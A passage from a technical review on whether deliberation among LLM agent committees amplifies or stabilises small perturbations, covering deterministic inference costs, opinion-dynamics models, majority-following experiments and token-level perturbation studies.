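The 20 calls involved no committee, yet a rounding difference had already become a different word or a different preference vector within a single reply. An agent that writes its preferences to two decimal places cannot change them by less than 0.01, which is large compared with a rounding error. Much of the amplification therefore happens inside the model, before any other agent has read the reply. For this reason, the calls do not support Shimao and colleagues' conclusion that the committee is a "chaos amplifier", which turns an infinitesimal seed of noise into widely separated trajectories.

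### What deterministic serving costs

Engineers can either fix the order of addition or make the rounding errors smaller. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order by writing "batch-invariant" versions of the programs that do the sums. These process a request the same way whatever the batch size. In its test, a server took 26 seconds for 1,000 short texts with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

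Other researchers measured larger losses. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on a server. Only one needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 had to go through the slower programs, so output fell by more than half, from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant programs reduced a server's output by up to 74 per cent.

Both groups propose faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recompute short stretches of it in batches of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server discards that token and everything after it, then resumes from that point. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through the check, and more than half of those pass without a correction. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch with dummy requests during generation to keep its size constant. In one measurement, a generation step took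 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant programs and 32.6 with their method. Their guarantee holds only as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

Making the errors smaller also reduces divergence across different GPUs. Calculating everything in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced memory use by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before use, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of texts then diverged. Cooper and colleagues combined 32-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of addition. Across three GPUs, three models and four sets of questions, only one question still produced different texts, and its final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

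Deterministic modes are now available in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented SGLang's version, which builds on work by Thinking Machines Lab. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit by bit under different batch sizes and other changes in how the server handled a request. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every kind, and in one configuration vLLM's logits matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batches. A mismatch in the logits may not change a token, but it means that replay is not guaranteed. Qin and colleagues' own program matched in all 5,488 tests, but it ran more slowly than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

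Users of commercial models have much weaker guarantees. OpenAI lets developers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but promises only a "best effort" at repeatable output. A seed cannot help with rounding, and at temperature 0 there are no random draws to fix. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service, warns that answers can vary even with the same seed and server configuration, and that requests allowing longer outputs are generally less repeatable. That would be expected if each additional token is another chance of a flip. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. According to a user's post on its developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and does not offer it in another.

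### What exact replay leaves unsolved

If a committee has recommended single-payer insurance, exact replay lets an auditor confirm that the stored transcript came from the stated models and brief. The auditor can also delete one argument, rerun the rest and know that any later difference results from the deletion. Exact replay requires deterministic serving for every agent, so a single commercial model without it prevents exact replay. In practice, anyone who needs exact replay will have to run the models on their own hardware.

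Fixing the order of addition ensures that a near-tie produces the same token in every run, but it does not remove the near-tie. In the Feynman experiment, the leading candidates for the next words after "in" still had nearly equal probabilities, and another equally legitimate order of addition could have produced a different text in all 1,000 runs. A committee could likewise return the same decision in every run until someone replaced the GPU or updated the software, and then return a different one. Higher precision reduces the number of flips because it makes the shifts smaller. Cooper and colleagues found that each tenfold gain in precision prevents about nine flips in ten.

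Neither remedy helps with input sensitivity, because a reworded brief would change the logits even if the arithmetic were perfect. The definition of determinism proposed by Qin and colleagues requires identical logits only when two requests have the same prompt, random state and configuration.

Cooper and colleagues found by accident that changing only the date in a prompt can change a model's output. The standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts before and after differed only in the date, and the texts diverged on up to 37.6 per cent of problems that would otherwise have matched. This happened with both their standard and deterministic software, and stopped only when they kept the date constant.

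Computational noise can explain differences between identical runs on commercial servers, including those in the first committee study, but not differences between wordings, which Shimao and colleagues also found under exact replay.

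## The case that deliberation pulls committees towards stable outcomes

Agents that talk to one another usually end up agreeing. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents debated questions on which they had initially split two to one. By the twelfth round, roughly 94 to 99 per cent of these groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent when the agents reflected instead of debating. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found the same tendency in 362 debates between agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, although nobody had told the agents to seek agreement. Their final positions were closer together after seven rounds than after three.

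On the stabilising view, this pull towards agreement also protects the committee's decision, because if a rewording or a rounding error gives one agent an unusual opinion, the others will draw that agent back towards their own view. Mathematical models of opinion change, which social scientists first developed to describe people, show when this works.

### Why averaging shrinks disagreement

The simplest of these models is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In every round, each agent moves part of the way towards the average opinion of the agents it listens to. Suppose two agents rate their support for single-payer insurance at 0.60 and 0.40, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other. After one round they are at 0.55 and 0.45, and after two they are at 0.525 and 0.475. If each agent moves by a fraction ε of the gap, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ε. Here ε is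 1/4, so the gap halves each round and both agents approach 0.50.

If a rewording raises the first agent's initial support from 0.60 to 0.64, the consensus rises from 0.50 to 0.52, half as much. In a committee of five agents with equal influence, the same change would move the consensus by only 0.008. Averaging can never increase the largest gap between an agent's opinion in one run and the same agent's opinion in another.

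However, averaging doesn't remove the difference either. The two agents' average support starts at 0.50 in the original run and 0.52 in the reworded one, and discussion doesn't change it. The divergence slope compares the committees' averages, so it would be zero for these two runs. If the rewording had raised both agents' support by 0.04, the consensus would have moved by the full 0.04.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, allows for stubbornness. It mixes the DeGroot result with the agent's initial opinion:

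x_i(k+1) = λ × (DeGroot result) + (1 − λ) × x_i(0),

where x_i(k) is agent i's opinion in round k and λ is its susceptibility to influence. With λ = 0.8, the two agents stop at about 0.53 and 0.47, and a third of their disagreement survives. Their average is still 0.50, or 0.52 after the rewording. In both models, then, the discussion preserves a trace of where it started.

### Hidden anchors

For a difference between runs to die out, something must draw the agents to a place that does not depend on their starting points. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose that each agent has an internal belief, or anchor, which keeps pulling on its stated opinion whatever the other agents write. Their model is

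x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) − α Σ (x_i(k) − x_j(k)) − β_i (x_i(k) − b_i).

The sum runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. α is the strength of their pull, and β_i is the strength of the pull from the anchor, b_i. If β_i is zero, the model reduces to DeGroot's. Pokharel and Dantu treat Friedkin–Johnsen as the special case in which the anchor is the agent's initial opinion.

The table compares the three models in the two-agent example. The last row assumes anchors of 0.90 and 0.70, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.34 for both agents.

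| | Original run | Reworded run | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.64 and 0.40 | 0.02 |
| End, DeGroot | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.02 |
| End, Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.56 and 0.48 | 0.02 |
| End, hidden anchors | 0.84 and 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.76 | 0 |

With anchors, the gap between the two runs shrinks by 34 per cent in every round, so only an eighth of it is left after five rounds. The agents do not have to agree completely for this to happen, since they finish at 0.84 and 0.76 in both runs.

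A pull of this kind would also limit the effect of the noise that servers add at every call. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives a bound for errors that build up in a simulation, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose each round multiplies the existing gap by L and adds a new difference of at most ε. If L is below 1, the gap can never exceed ε/(1 − L). With L = 0.66 and ε = 0.01, that limit is about 0.03, however long the discussion lasts. If L is exactly 1, as with averaging, the gap can reach 0.20 after 20 rounds. If L is above 1, the gap can grow exponentially. The case where L is below 1 is the strongest form of the stabilising view, because runs should stay close even with new perturbations in every round.

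Pokharel and Dantu looked for anchors in discussions of medical diagnoses. Three agents, arranged in a ring, each received a list of symptoms and ranked the likely diseases, giving each a probability. In each of five further rounds, every agent read its own last answer and one neighbour's, then revised its ranking. The researchers ran each of ten cases on three models with three random seeds, for 90 runs.

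In one run, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate. Neither averaging model can produce such a rise, because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above its initial range in 77 per cent of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 27 per cent with gpt-oss-20b and 23 per cent with Qwen3-32B.

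The anchors never appear in a transcript, so Pokharel and Dantu inferred them from how the agents moved. Suppose an agent agrees with its neighbour, so that only the anchor can pull on it. If it moves up by 0.10 from an opinion of 0.50, but by only 0.04 from 0.70, then β must be 0.3 and the anchor b about 0.83. With real data, the researchers used least squares to fit α, β and b to all the observed movements.

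In the last round, the opinions lay within the range of the anchors in 74 per cent of runs for Llama and Qwen, and in 60 per cent for gpt-oss. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because Pokharel and Dantu fitted the anchors to the same discussions, and the resting point of a model fitted to a discussion tends to be near where the discussion stopped.

A harder test was to fit the model to two seeds and predict the movements in the third. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44 per cent of the variance, against about 5 per cent for the averaging models. For Qwen it did slightly worse than the averaging models, and for gpt-oss its predictions were worse than guessing the average movement. The anchors for Qwen and gpt-oss lay close to the agents' initial opinions, which makes these agents nearly Friedkin–Johnsen agents, whose initial opinions have a lasting influence.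 Pokharel and Dantu concede that their hidden anchor is "close to a single-model phenomenon".

Even a strong anchor keeps a committee's outcome stable only if the perturbation doesn't change the anchor. A rewording stays in the brief, so it might shift the anchor itself, and discussion would then pull the original and reworded runs towards different outcomes.

### When a committee forgets where it started

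Instead of inferring anchors, an experimenter can start the same discussion from different opinions and see whether it ends in the same place. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, did this with several recent models, whose agents stated opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. He summarises the result as

final average = (1 − κ) × initial average + κ × p,

where p is the answer that the model itself favours. If κ is 0, the group merely averages its members' opinions, and a difference at the start survives in full. If κ is 1, the start makes no difference.

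Whether agents converged on one answer or averaged their starting opinions depended on the question and the model. When groups estimated how much of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen3.7-max agents ended near 71 per cent whether they had started high or low. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agents came close to doing the same, while DeepSeek and Gemini agents averaged their starting estimates. On debatable subjects, such as remote work and nuclear power, agents from all four models Yang tested ended almost exactly at the average of their starting opinions.

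The effect of a committee's starting point seems to fade most readily on factual questions, where the model already has an answer. The choice between single-payer insurance and a public option looks much more like the debatable subjects, where a small initial difference neither grew nor faded. That makes it a difficult case for the view that deliberation stabilises outcomes.

Yang also found that agents within a group agree less consistently than the debate studies suggest. When six agents discussed a subject in free text, groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents finished with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, respectively. Agents in the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups remained 59 to 76 points apart. He ran each discussion only five times per model, but the difference between the groups is very large.

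### Where open-ended debates settle

Ko and Geiping found evidence of attractors without assuming any equation. They had two copies of the same model debate each other, and repeated this with seven models and 20 controversial topics. The conversations began in a common region of the text space and then moved apart, each towards a region typical of its model. This also happened when they removed the assigned roles of supporter and opponent. They conclude that where a conversation ends depends more on the model than on the topic.

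Part of that conclusion follows from the method. Before comparing responses, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average of all responses on the same topic. This is a sensible way to look for style, but it removes most of the effect of the topic.

Their score for how well the regions separate has a similar problem. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that average squared distance equals the sum of the two spreads plus the squared distance between the two centres, so the score exceeds 1 for any data. Two sets that overlapped completely with equal spreads would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, with four models below 2. The plotted trajectories do separate by model, so the regions may well be real, but the score adds little support.

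When two different models debated, their end points were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. The reduction in distance ranged from 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3 per cent for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Influence was also uneven, with Claude Haiku moving least and drawing its partners towards its tendency to comment on the conversation.

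None of this guarantees a stable decision. After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked the agents how far they supported the proposal under debate. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to soften their positions whether they had to support or oppose the proposal, and some GPT agents that had to oppose it came to support it. Grok agents kept an extreme position throughout, even as their texts became more like those of their opponents.

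### Following the majority

Agents on a committee vote by choosing between options, so the most relevant models are those in which agents make such a choice. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied the simplest case in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which Science Advances published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

The researchers split the agents evenly between two meaningless options. They then picked one agent at a time at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no reason to prefer either option and no instruction to agree.

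If N_A agents support option A and N_B support option B, the balance of opinion is

m = (N_A − N_B)/N,

which runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at each value of m. For nine of the ten models they tested, a single curve fitted well:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. The number β, called the majority force, differs between models and is separate from the anchor strength in Pokharel and Dantu's equation. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. If β is 2 and 60 per cent of the group supports A, then m is 0.2 and the agent has a 69 per cent chance of choosing A. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet align.

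In a large group, m settles where it reproduces itself, which means that

m = tanh(βm).

When β is less than 1, the only solution is an even split, so the group never forms a lasting majority. When β is greater than 1, the even split becomes unstable and two stable solutions appear, one with a majority for A and one with a majority of the same size for B. These two solutions are attractors, and the even split is the border between their basins.

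Most of the models followed the majority strongly. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For most models, the majority force, β, weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group can reach unanimity in a reasonable time only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The resulting limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could coordinate in groups of 1,000, the largest size in the study.

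ScienceAlert notes that the experiment left out most of what real decisions involve, including memory, unequal information and consequences. The agents also exchanged no arguments. Members of a policy committee could resist a majority for good reasons, or follow it faster because it supplies more arguments.

### Agreement within a run and between runs

De Marzo and colleagues measured agreement as the size of m, ignoring its sign, so a unanimous group gets the highest score, 1, whether it chose A or B. Every run started from an even split, and the researchers kept swapping the options' names to cancel any preference for one of them. By symmetry, each option should win about half the time. Across 20 such runs, decision fragility would average about 0.41, even though the agents in every run agreed completely.

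Agents can thus converge within each run while the runs diverge from one another. A simplified version of the majority model shows both at once. Suppose a very large group has a majority force of 2 and all the agents choose again in every round. The balance of opinion then follows

m(t+1) = tanh(2m(t)).

One run starts with 51 per cent support for A, the other with 49 per cent:

| Round | Support for A, first run | Support for A, second run | Gap between the runs (points) | Chance that two agents in the same run agree |
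|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 15.8 | 51.3% |
| 6 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 79.8 | 81.8% |
| 9 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 95.6 | 95.7% |

By round 9, agents almost always agree with others in the same run and disagree with those in different runs. Both patterns arise because agents that follow the majority increase its lead, so a lead of two points grows to four, then to nearly eight.

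The same rule shrinks differences from other starting points. If the two runs start with 60 and 62 per cent support for A, both approach 97.9 per cent and the gap disappears. Whether this committee amplifies a small difference between runs therefore depends on how evenly it is split at the time. Each round roughly doubles the difference near an even split and cuts it to about a sixth near consensus.

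Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed this combination in *Who Is the Influencer?*. In their game, a randomly chosen agent says one of three meaningless labels to another agent, which adds it to a memory of the labels it has heard. When all the agents were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, every group settled on a single label, but the winning label varied from run to run, which the researchers call a lottery.

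Questions with real content can work in a similar way. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that when three agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, they usually adopted the initial majority's answer. If a rewording of the question changes the initial answer of one agent in that majority, the other answer may gain the majority, and the debate will then tend to make it unanimous.

### How a shared bias makes runs agree

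Separate runs are more likely to reach the same outcome if something favours one attractor. To create such an imbalance, Minegishi and colleagues mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family and gave each model's agents a different starting label. In all seven families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. With Gemma 4, the largest model's label won in 78 per cent of trials. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, no model had a clear advantage.

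A preference shared by all the agents has the same effect. Suppose each agent in the simplified majority model leans slightly towards A and would choose it 52.5 per cent of the time if the group were evenly split. The border between the basins moves from 50 to about 47.5 per cent support for A, so runs that start at 51 and 49 per cent now both end with a large majority for A. The bias makes the decision more stable regardless of the quality of the discussion.

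*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) studied committees with such biases. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents put together an investment portfolio, and the bias was a preference for American shares. In another, six agents judged which of two answers was better, and the bias was a preference for answers written by their own model. At low temperatures, the committees settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. At temperatures of 0.8 and 1.4, this was less likely. Between the low and high temperatures, a change of about 0.1 could be enough to change the outcome.

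Okawa explains this with a majority model that includes the bias and the temperature. Without its random fluctuations, it is

m(t+1) = tanh[(λz·m(t) + h)/T],

where z is the number of agents that each agent can see, λ is now the strength of conformity, h is the shared bias and T is the temperature. When λz/T rises above about 1, a small bias can grow into a near-unanimous norm. In an infinitely large group, the change at this threshold would be abrupt. In a committee of three to ten agents it is more gradual, though it can still be steep. Mixing different models or temperatures weakened the biased consensus in her experiments, as the equation predicts.

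Discussion may not cause all of the effect, however. If λ is 0, so that the agents ignore one another, the equation becomes m = tanh(h/T). With a bias of 0.2, an agent would choose the favoured option about 60 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at T = 0.1. At low temperatures, identical agents will therefore agree without debate. On a task about gender bias, Okawa's estimates of λ for the GPT models were negative, which would mean that conformity did not drive their agreement.

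The evidence on temperature is also mixed. De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial change in agents' tendency to follow the majority between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, and Shimao and colleagues' most unstable policy committee was about as unstable at 0 as at 0.7. Temperature probably matters most when the agents' choices are close to a tie, and how close they are depends on the model and the question.

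Once a committee has settled, a change in conditions may not shift it. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in newer work his group found tipping points and hysteresis, meaning that undoing the cause of a shift does not undo the shift. The simplified majority model behaves the same way. A group that has settled on A will stay there unless the agents develop a bias towards B so strong that an agent facing an even split would choose B about 74 per cent of the time. At the start, a much smaller bias would have been enough to settle the group on B.

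The spread of trajectories in the five-agent policy experiments is therefore compatible with strong attractors. The average distance between trajectories does not measure whether the agents within a run agreed, and the deliberately balanced options would tend to place committees near a border between outcomes, where small differences grow. If deliberation does stabilise committees away from such borders, reversals should occur mainly in committees whose early preferences are almost tied, and a rewording should seldom change the outcome once four of the five agents clearly favour the same option.

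## Whether exchange between agents adds to a single model's sensitivity

A committee can be sensitive to the wording of its brief simply because the model behind its agents is. If one agent working alone departs from its usual recommendation on 6 of 20 rewordings, and a committee of such agents does the same, the discussion has not made the recommendation more sensitive, however far the committee's trajectories spread. Testing whether deliberation adds sensitivity requires comparing a committee with agents that do not read one another's messages, which few researchers have done.

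### From one token to the vote

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai traced how a disturbance in one agent's reply can reach the committee's vote. They chose five replies from an exactly replayed discussion of the health-financing brief. In each, they selected four of the first ten tokens: two with low margins, one with a median margin and one with a high margin.

At a selected token, the researchers disturbed the model's activations, h, which it updates layer by layer. They did this at layer 27, close to the output, replacing h with

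h′ = h + ε‖h‖v.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h, v is a direction of length 1, and ε is the scale, so ε = 0.01 gives a displacement one hundredth as long as h. Some directions came from differences that rewording the brief had produced inside the model, and others were random.

The researchers used eight scales, including zero. In the zero-scale trials, the software ran every step of the procedure but left h unchanged. All 1,280 of these trials reproduced the original tokens, so the procedure did not alter the text by itself.

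The text changed in 604 low-margin trials and in no high-margin ones, but these trials combine displacements of very different sizes. The published totals allow a breakdown for the low-margin tokens:

| Scale ε | Trials | Text changed within ten tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 3,200 | 142 | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 640 | 128 | 20.0% |
| 1.0 | 640 | 334 | 52.2% |

More than half of the changes come from displacements equal in length to h. The sample is also narrow despite the number of trials, because the low-margin trials disturb the same ten tokens 512 times each and the high-margin trials disturb only five.

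Further trials make it less likely that the contrast is specific to those tokens. When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected only tokens that carry content, to exclude punctuation, the text changed in 10.8 per cent of low-margin trials and in no high-margin ones. The low-margin and high-margin rates were 14.9 and 0.16 per cent in five other policy scenarios, and 17.2 per cent and zero in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Replacing the agents' names with neutral labels such as "Agent 1" gave lower rates, 5.1 and 0.3 per cent, but the contrast remained.

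The researchers also tested whether the margin itself explains the contrast. Treating the margin as a function of h, they calculated its gradient, g, which is the direction in which the margin grows fastest. A displacement along −g brings the two leading tokens closer to a tie, and a displacement along +g moves them further apart. The text changed in 43.3 per cent of 360 trials with the margin-reducing direction, and in 2.5 per cent with the margin-increasing direction at the same scales. (Some changes in the second group are to be expected, because the margin compares only two tokens and a large displacement can lift a third above both.)

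This is close to what the definition of a margin implies, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge. The test confirms that the expected relation holds in a complete model, where many later calculations could have obscured it. It also helps explain why other displacements had to be large to have much effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to g, so most of a random displacement doesn't change the margin.

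To see how a changed reply affected the rest of the discussion, the researchers rebuilt the transcript up to that reply, generated the reply with the displacement, and let the agents continue to round 20. Three of the 15 low-margin cases continued this way ended with a different decision. Random displacements that changed the text could also affect later preferences. The later discussion therefore seems to depend on the new text and how the other agents use it, regardless of the direction of the displacement.

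The researchers also measured how far the altered preferences were from the original ones in later rounds, using the area under the distance curve. They report a median of 0.121 for the low-margin cases. If this covers all 15 cases, at least eight committees changed their stated preferences, so the researchers' count of four with a changed preference or decision must leave out smaller shifts.

The experiment shows that changing a token can change a vote in these selected cases. It cannot show that this effect depends on the committee, because it has no single-agent comparison, and a token change can also affect a lone model's later output when the model reads its own earlier text.

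### Divergence within one model's reasoning

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied that route in a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with greedy decoding. It is a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They shifted the numbers that represent the prompt by a total distance of 0.00025 to 0.0005, too little to correspond to any change of words. They then compared the texts the model generated from slightly different starting points.

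About 90 per cent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first, both versions produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. The remaining difference was invisible in the text until it changed which token was chosen, after which the two texts diverged quickly. The number of tokens before this happened varied widely between pairs. Because the distance grew in jumps, an exponential curve generally fitted it poorly.

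Within the model, by contrast, a small disturbance behaves smoothly. It grows in the early layers, stays roughly level through the middle ones and shrinks in the last few. In the middle layers, its size is almost exactly proportional to the size of the original shift. Jaca and colleagues found that self-attention and the feed-forward blocks can enlarge a disturbance, while normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between them, counteracts the growth. They repeated this layer-by-layer analysis on a second model, Phi-4-mini, and got similar results.

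A further experiment shows what keeps a hidden difference alive. Self-attention is the part of the model that lets each new token draw on earlier ones, and the researchers limited how many earlier tokens it could use:

- With a window of one token, nothing could carry the disturbance forward, and the texts never diverged.
- With very small windows, the disturbed prompt dominated the first few tokens, and the texts diverged almost at once.
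- With medium windows, the surrounding context kept the first tokens the same. Identical new tokens then filled the window, the disturbed prompt dropped out of it, and the texts never diverged.
- With large windows, the prompt stayed within reach and the texts diverged after a delay.

A committee under exact replay follows a similar rule. If one altered reply makes two runs differ, but their last 15 arguments and their tables of preferences later become identical again, every subsequent message must also be identical because the agents read the same text. The influence of a reworded brief cannot end this way, because the agents keep reading the brief throughout, as a model keeps reading the prompt in the largest windows.

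The generation experiments used only one small model, and Jaca and colleagues measured distances between internal states and between sentences, which do not show whether the final answers differed. But a single model can turn a small difference in its internal states into different text without a second agent. This could happen at many points in a committee's 100 messages, even if the agents ignored one another.

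### One-shot votes and isolated revision

The closest thing the five-agent policy study has to a comparison without exchange is its one-shot vote, in which the agents judged each wording without discussion. Shimao and colleagues often found less fragility in this vote than after deliberation, especially on health financing, income support and climate policy. They report this pattern in the main text without figures and note that it does not hold in every setting.

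In the committees without assigned roles, five copies of one model read the same brief under greedy decoding. They will all give the same answer unless their labels make a difference, so the baseline majority vote is equivalent to a single model's judgement. In these conditions the study therefore compares a committee with a single model, and its average result favours the amplification view.

However, the deliberating agents write 20 messages each, while the one-shot agents answer only once. A single agent that reconsidered the brief 20 times would also pass through many near-ties and build on its own earlier arguments, so it might become just as sensitive to the wording. Since the study has no such condition, the greater fragility after deliberation could come from the exchange, the extra text, or both.

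*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of baseline can matter, although it measures accuracy instead of sensitivity. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems, the model Ministral-3-8B answered 24.7 per cent correctly in one attempt and 20.7 per cent after debating with copies of itself, a drop of 4 points. When each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others' answers, accuracy was 48.3 per cent. Accuracy after debate was almost 28 points below this second baseline, which gives the agents the same chance to reconsider.

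*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this kind of baseline to study the effect of misinformation. Groups of three Llama-3.3-70B agents answered 98 questions from the CWQ test after none, one, two or all three of them had read misinformation. The agents either debated and then voted, or each revised its own answer in isolation.

| Agents exposed to misinformation | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with isolated revision |
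|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| 1 of 3 | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 37.4% | 31.3% |

When all three agents were misinformed, accuracy fell by 13.6 points with debate and 21.8 points without it, so debate reduced the damage in this case. The isolated agents ran at a higher temperature, but their accuracy fell by almost as much, 21.4 points, when they were rerun at the debaters' temperature. When only one agent was misinformed, accuracy fell by 3.0 points with debate and 1.4 points without it, a difference far too small to interpret with 98 questions.

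Unlike a rewording, false information is a reason to change an answer, so these results cannot replace a test of perturbations. They do show that such a test is feasible. To test a policy committee, researchers would give the same 20 rewordings to agents that deliberate and to agents that write the same number of messages without reading one another's. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai list a similar comparison as future work.

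### Two agents in a repeated game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Ye and colleagues, both sides of the comparison play the same number of rounds. In each round, the two players receive 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 5 points and the other receives nothing.

The researchers gave an agent the same strategic persona in three formats: plain sentences, a bulleted list (which they call "descriptive") and a table. All three included instructions to maximise long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit, though the wording differed slightly. The agent played either a copy of itself with the same persona or one of four opponents that followed fixed rules. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

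Ye and colleagues define the effect of interaction as

A = S(LLM) − S(fixed).

S(LLM) is the size of the change in the cooperation rate when two agents play each other and both switch format. S(fixed) is the size of the change against a fixed opponent, averaged over the four. A positive A means amplification and a negative A means attenuation. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 30 games in each condition:

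| Model | Plain to list, fixed opponents | Plain to list, two agents | Plain to table, fixed opponents | Plain to table, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Retaliation could explain why a list had a much larger effect between two agents for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in the first round and after any round in which the other player cooperated, but always defects after the other player defects. Against an opponent that always cooperates, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.80 reduces the agent's cooperation rate from 99 to 80 per cent. When two such agents play each other, lowering p for both reduces their average cooperation rate over ten rounds from 95 to 36 per cent, because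 each defection makes the other agent defect in the next round.

When a table replaced the list, interaction almost eliminated the effect for GPT-5.2 and cut it by two thirds for Claude Haiku 4.5. For these two models, interaction amplified the effect of one format change and reduced that of another, even though both changes applied to the same persona.

The GPT-5.2 figures also show a problem with the comparison. Two agents with the plain persona cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds, and two with the table did so in 97 per cent. In such games, each agent sees almost the same moves as it would against an opponent that always cooperates, or against tit-for-tat. Changing the format should therefore make little difference against either opponent. Even if it made the largest possible difference against the other two opponents, the average over all four could not be much above 50 points, but it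 is 58.9.

The two settings must have differed in something besides the opponent's moves, possibly the wording of the prompts. In the game history, the other player is "Opponent" in games against fixed rules and apparently "Other agent" in games between two models. That difference could matter in an experiment on the effects of small changes in presentation, so the values of A may combine the effect of interaction with the effect of a different prompt.

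Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and how they presented its history. Across all 12 comparisons for each of the four models, interaction amplified the effect in 9 of 48 cases, attenuated it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24. Ten of the 15 attenuations came from Claude Haiku 4.5. The amplifications tended to be larger. Six exceeded 28 points, whereas only the two changes from plain text to a table produced attenuations above 10 points. The researchers did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons, so two or three of the 24 detectable differences could be due to chance.

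### Choices in a simulated social network

In the same study, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed stance on stronger regulation of advanced AI, from strong opposition to strong support. Active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers presented each agent's persona either as a bulleted list or as prose.

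For GPT-5.2, the persona format hardly affected which kind of action the agents chose, but it often affected which target they chose. In matched decisions, the agents chose the same kind of action 99.7 per cent of the time but the same target only 55.1 per cent. Some of the difference in targets could come from random sampling, or from agents seeing different posts in later rounds. With prose personas, the agents also directed more of their replies and reposts at agents with a different stance.

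The researchers then examined the pattern of interaction across the whole network:

| Model | Change in choosing a target with another stance (points) | Change in share of interactions within a stance group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.15 | −5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.93 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.31 | −2.3 |
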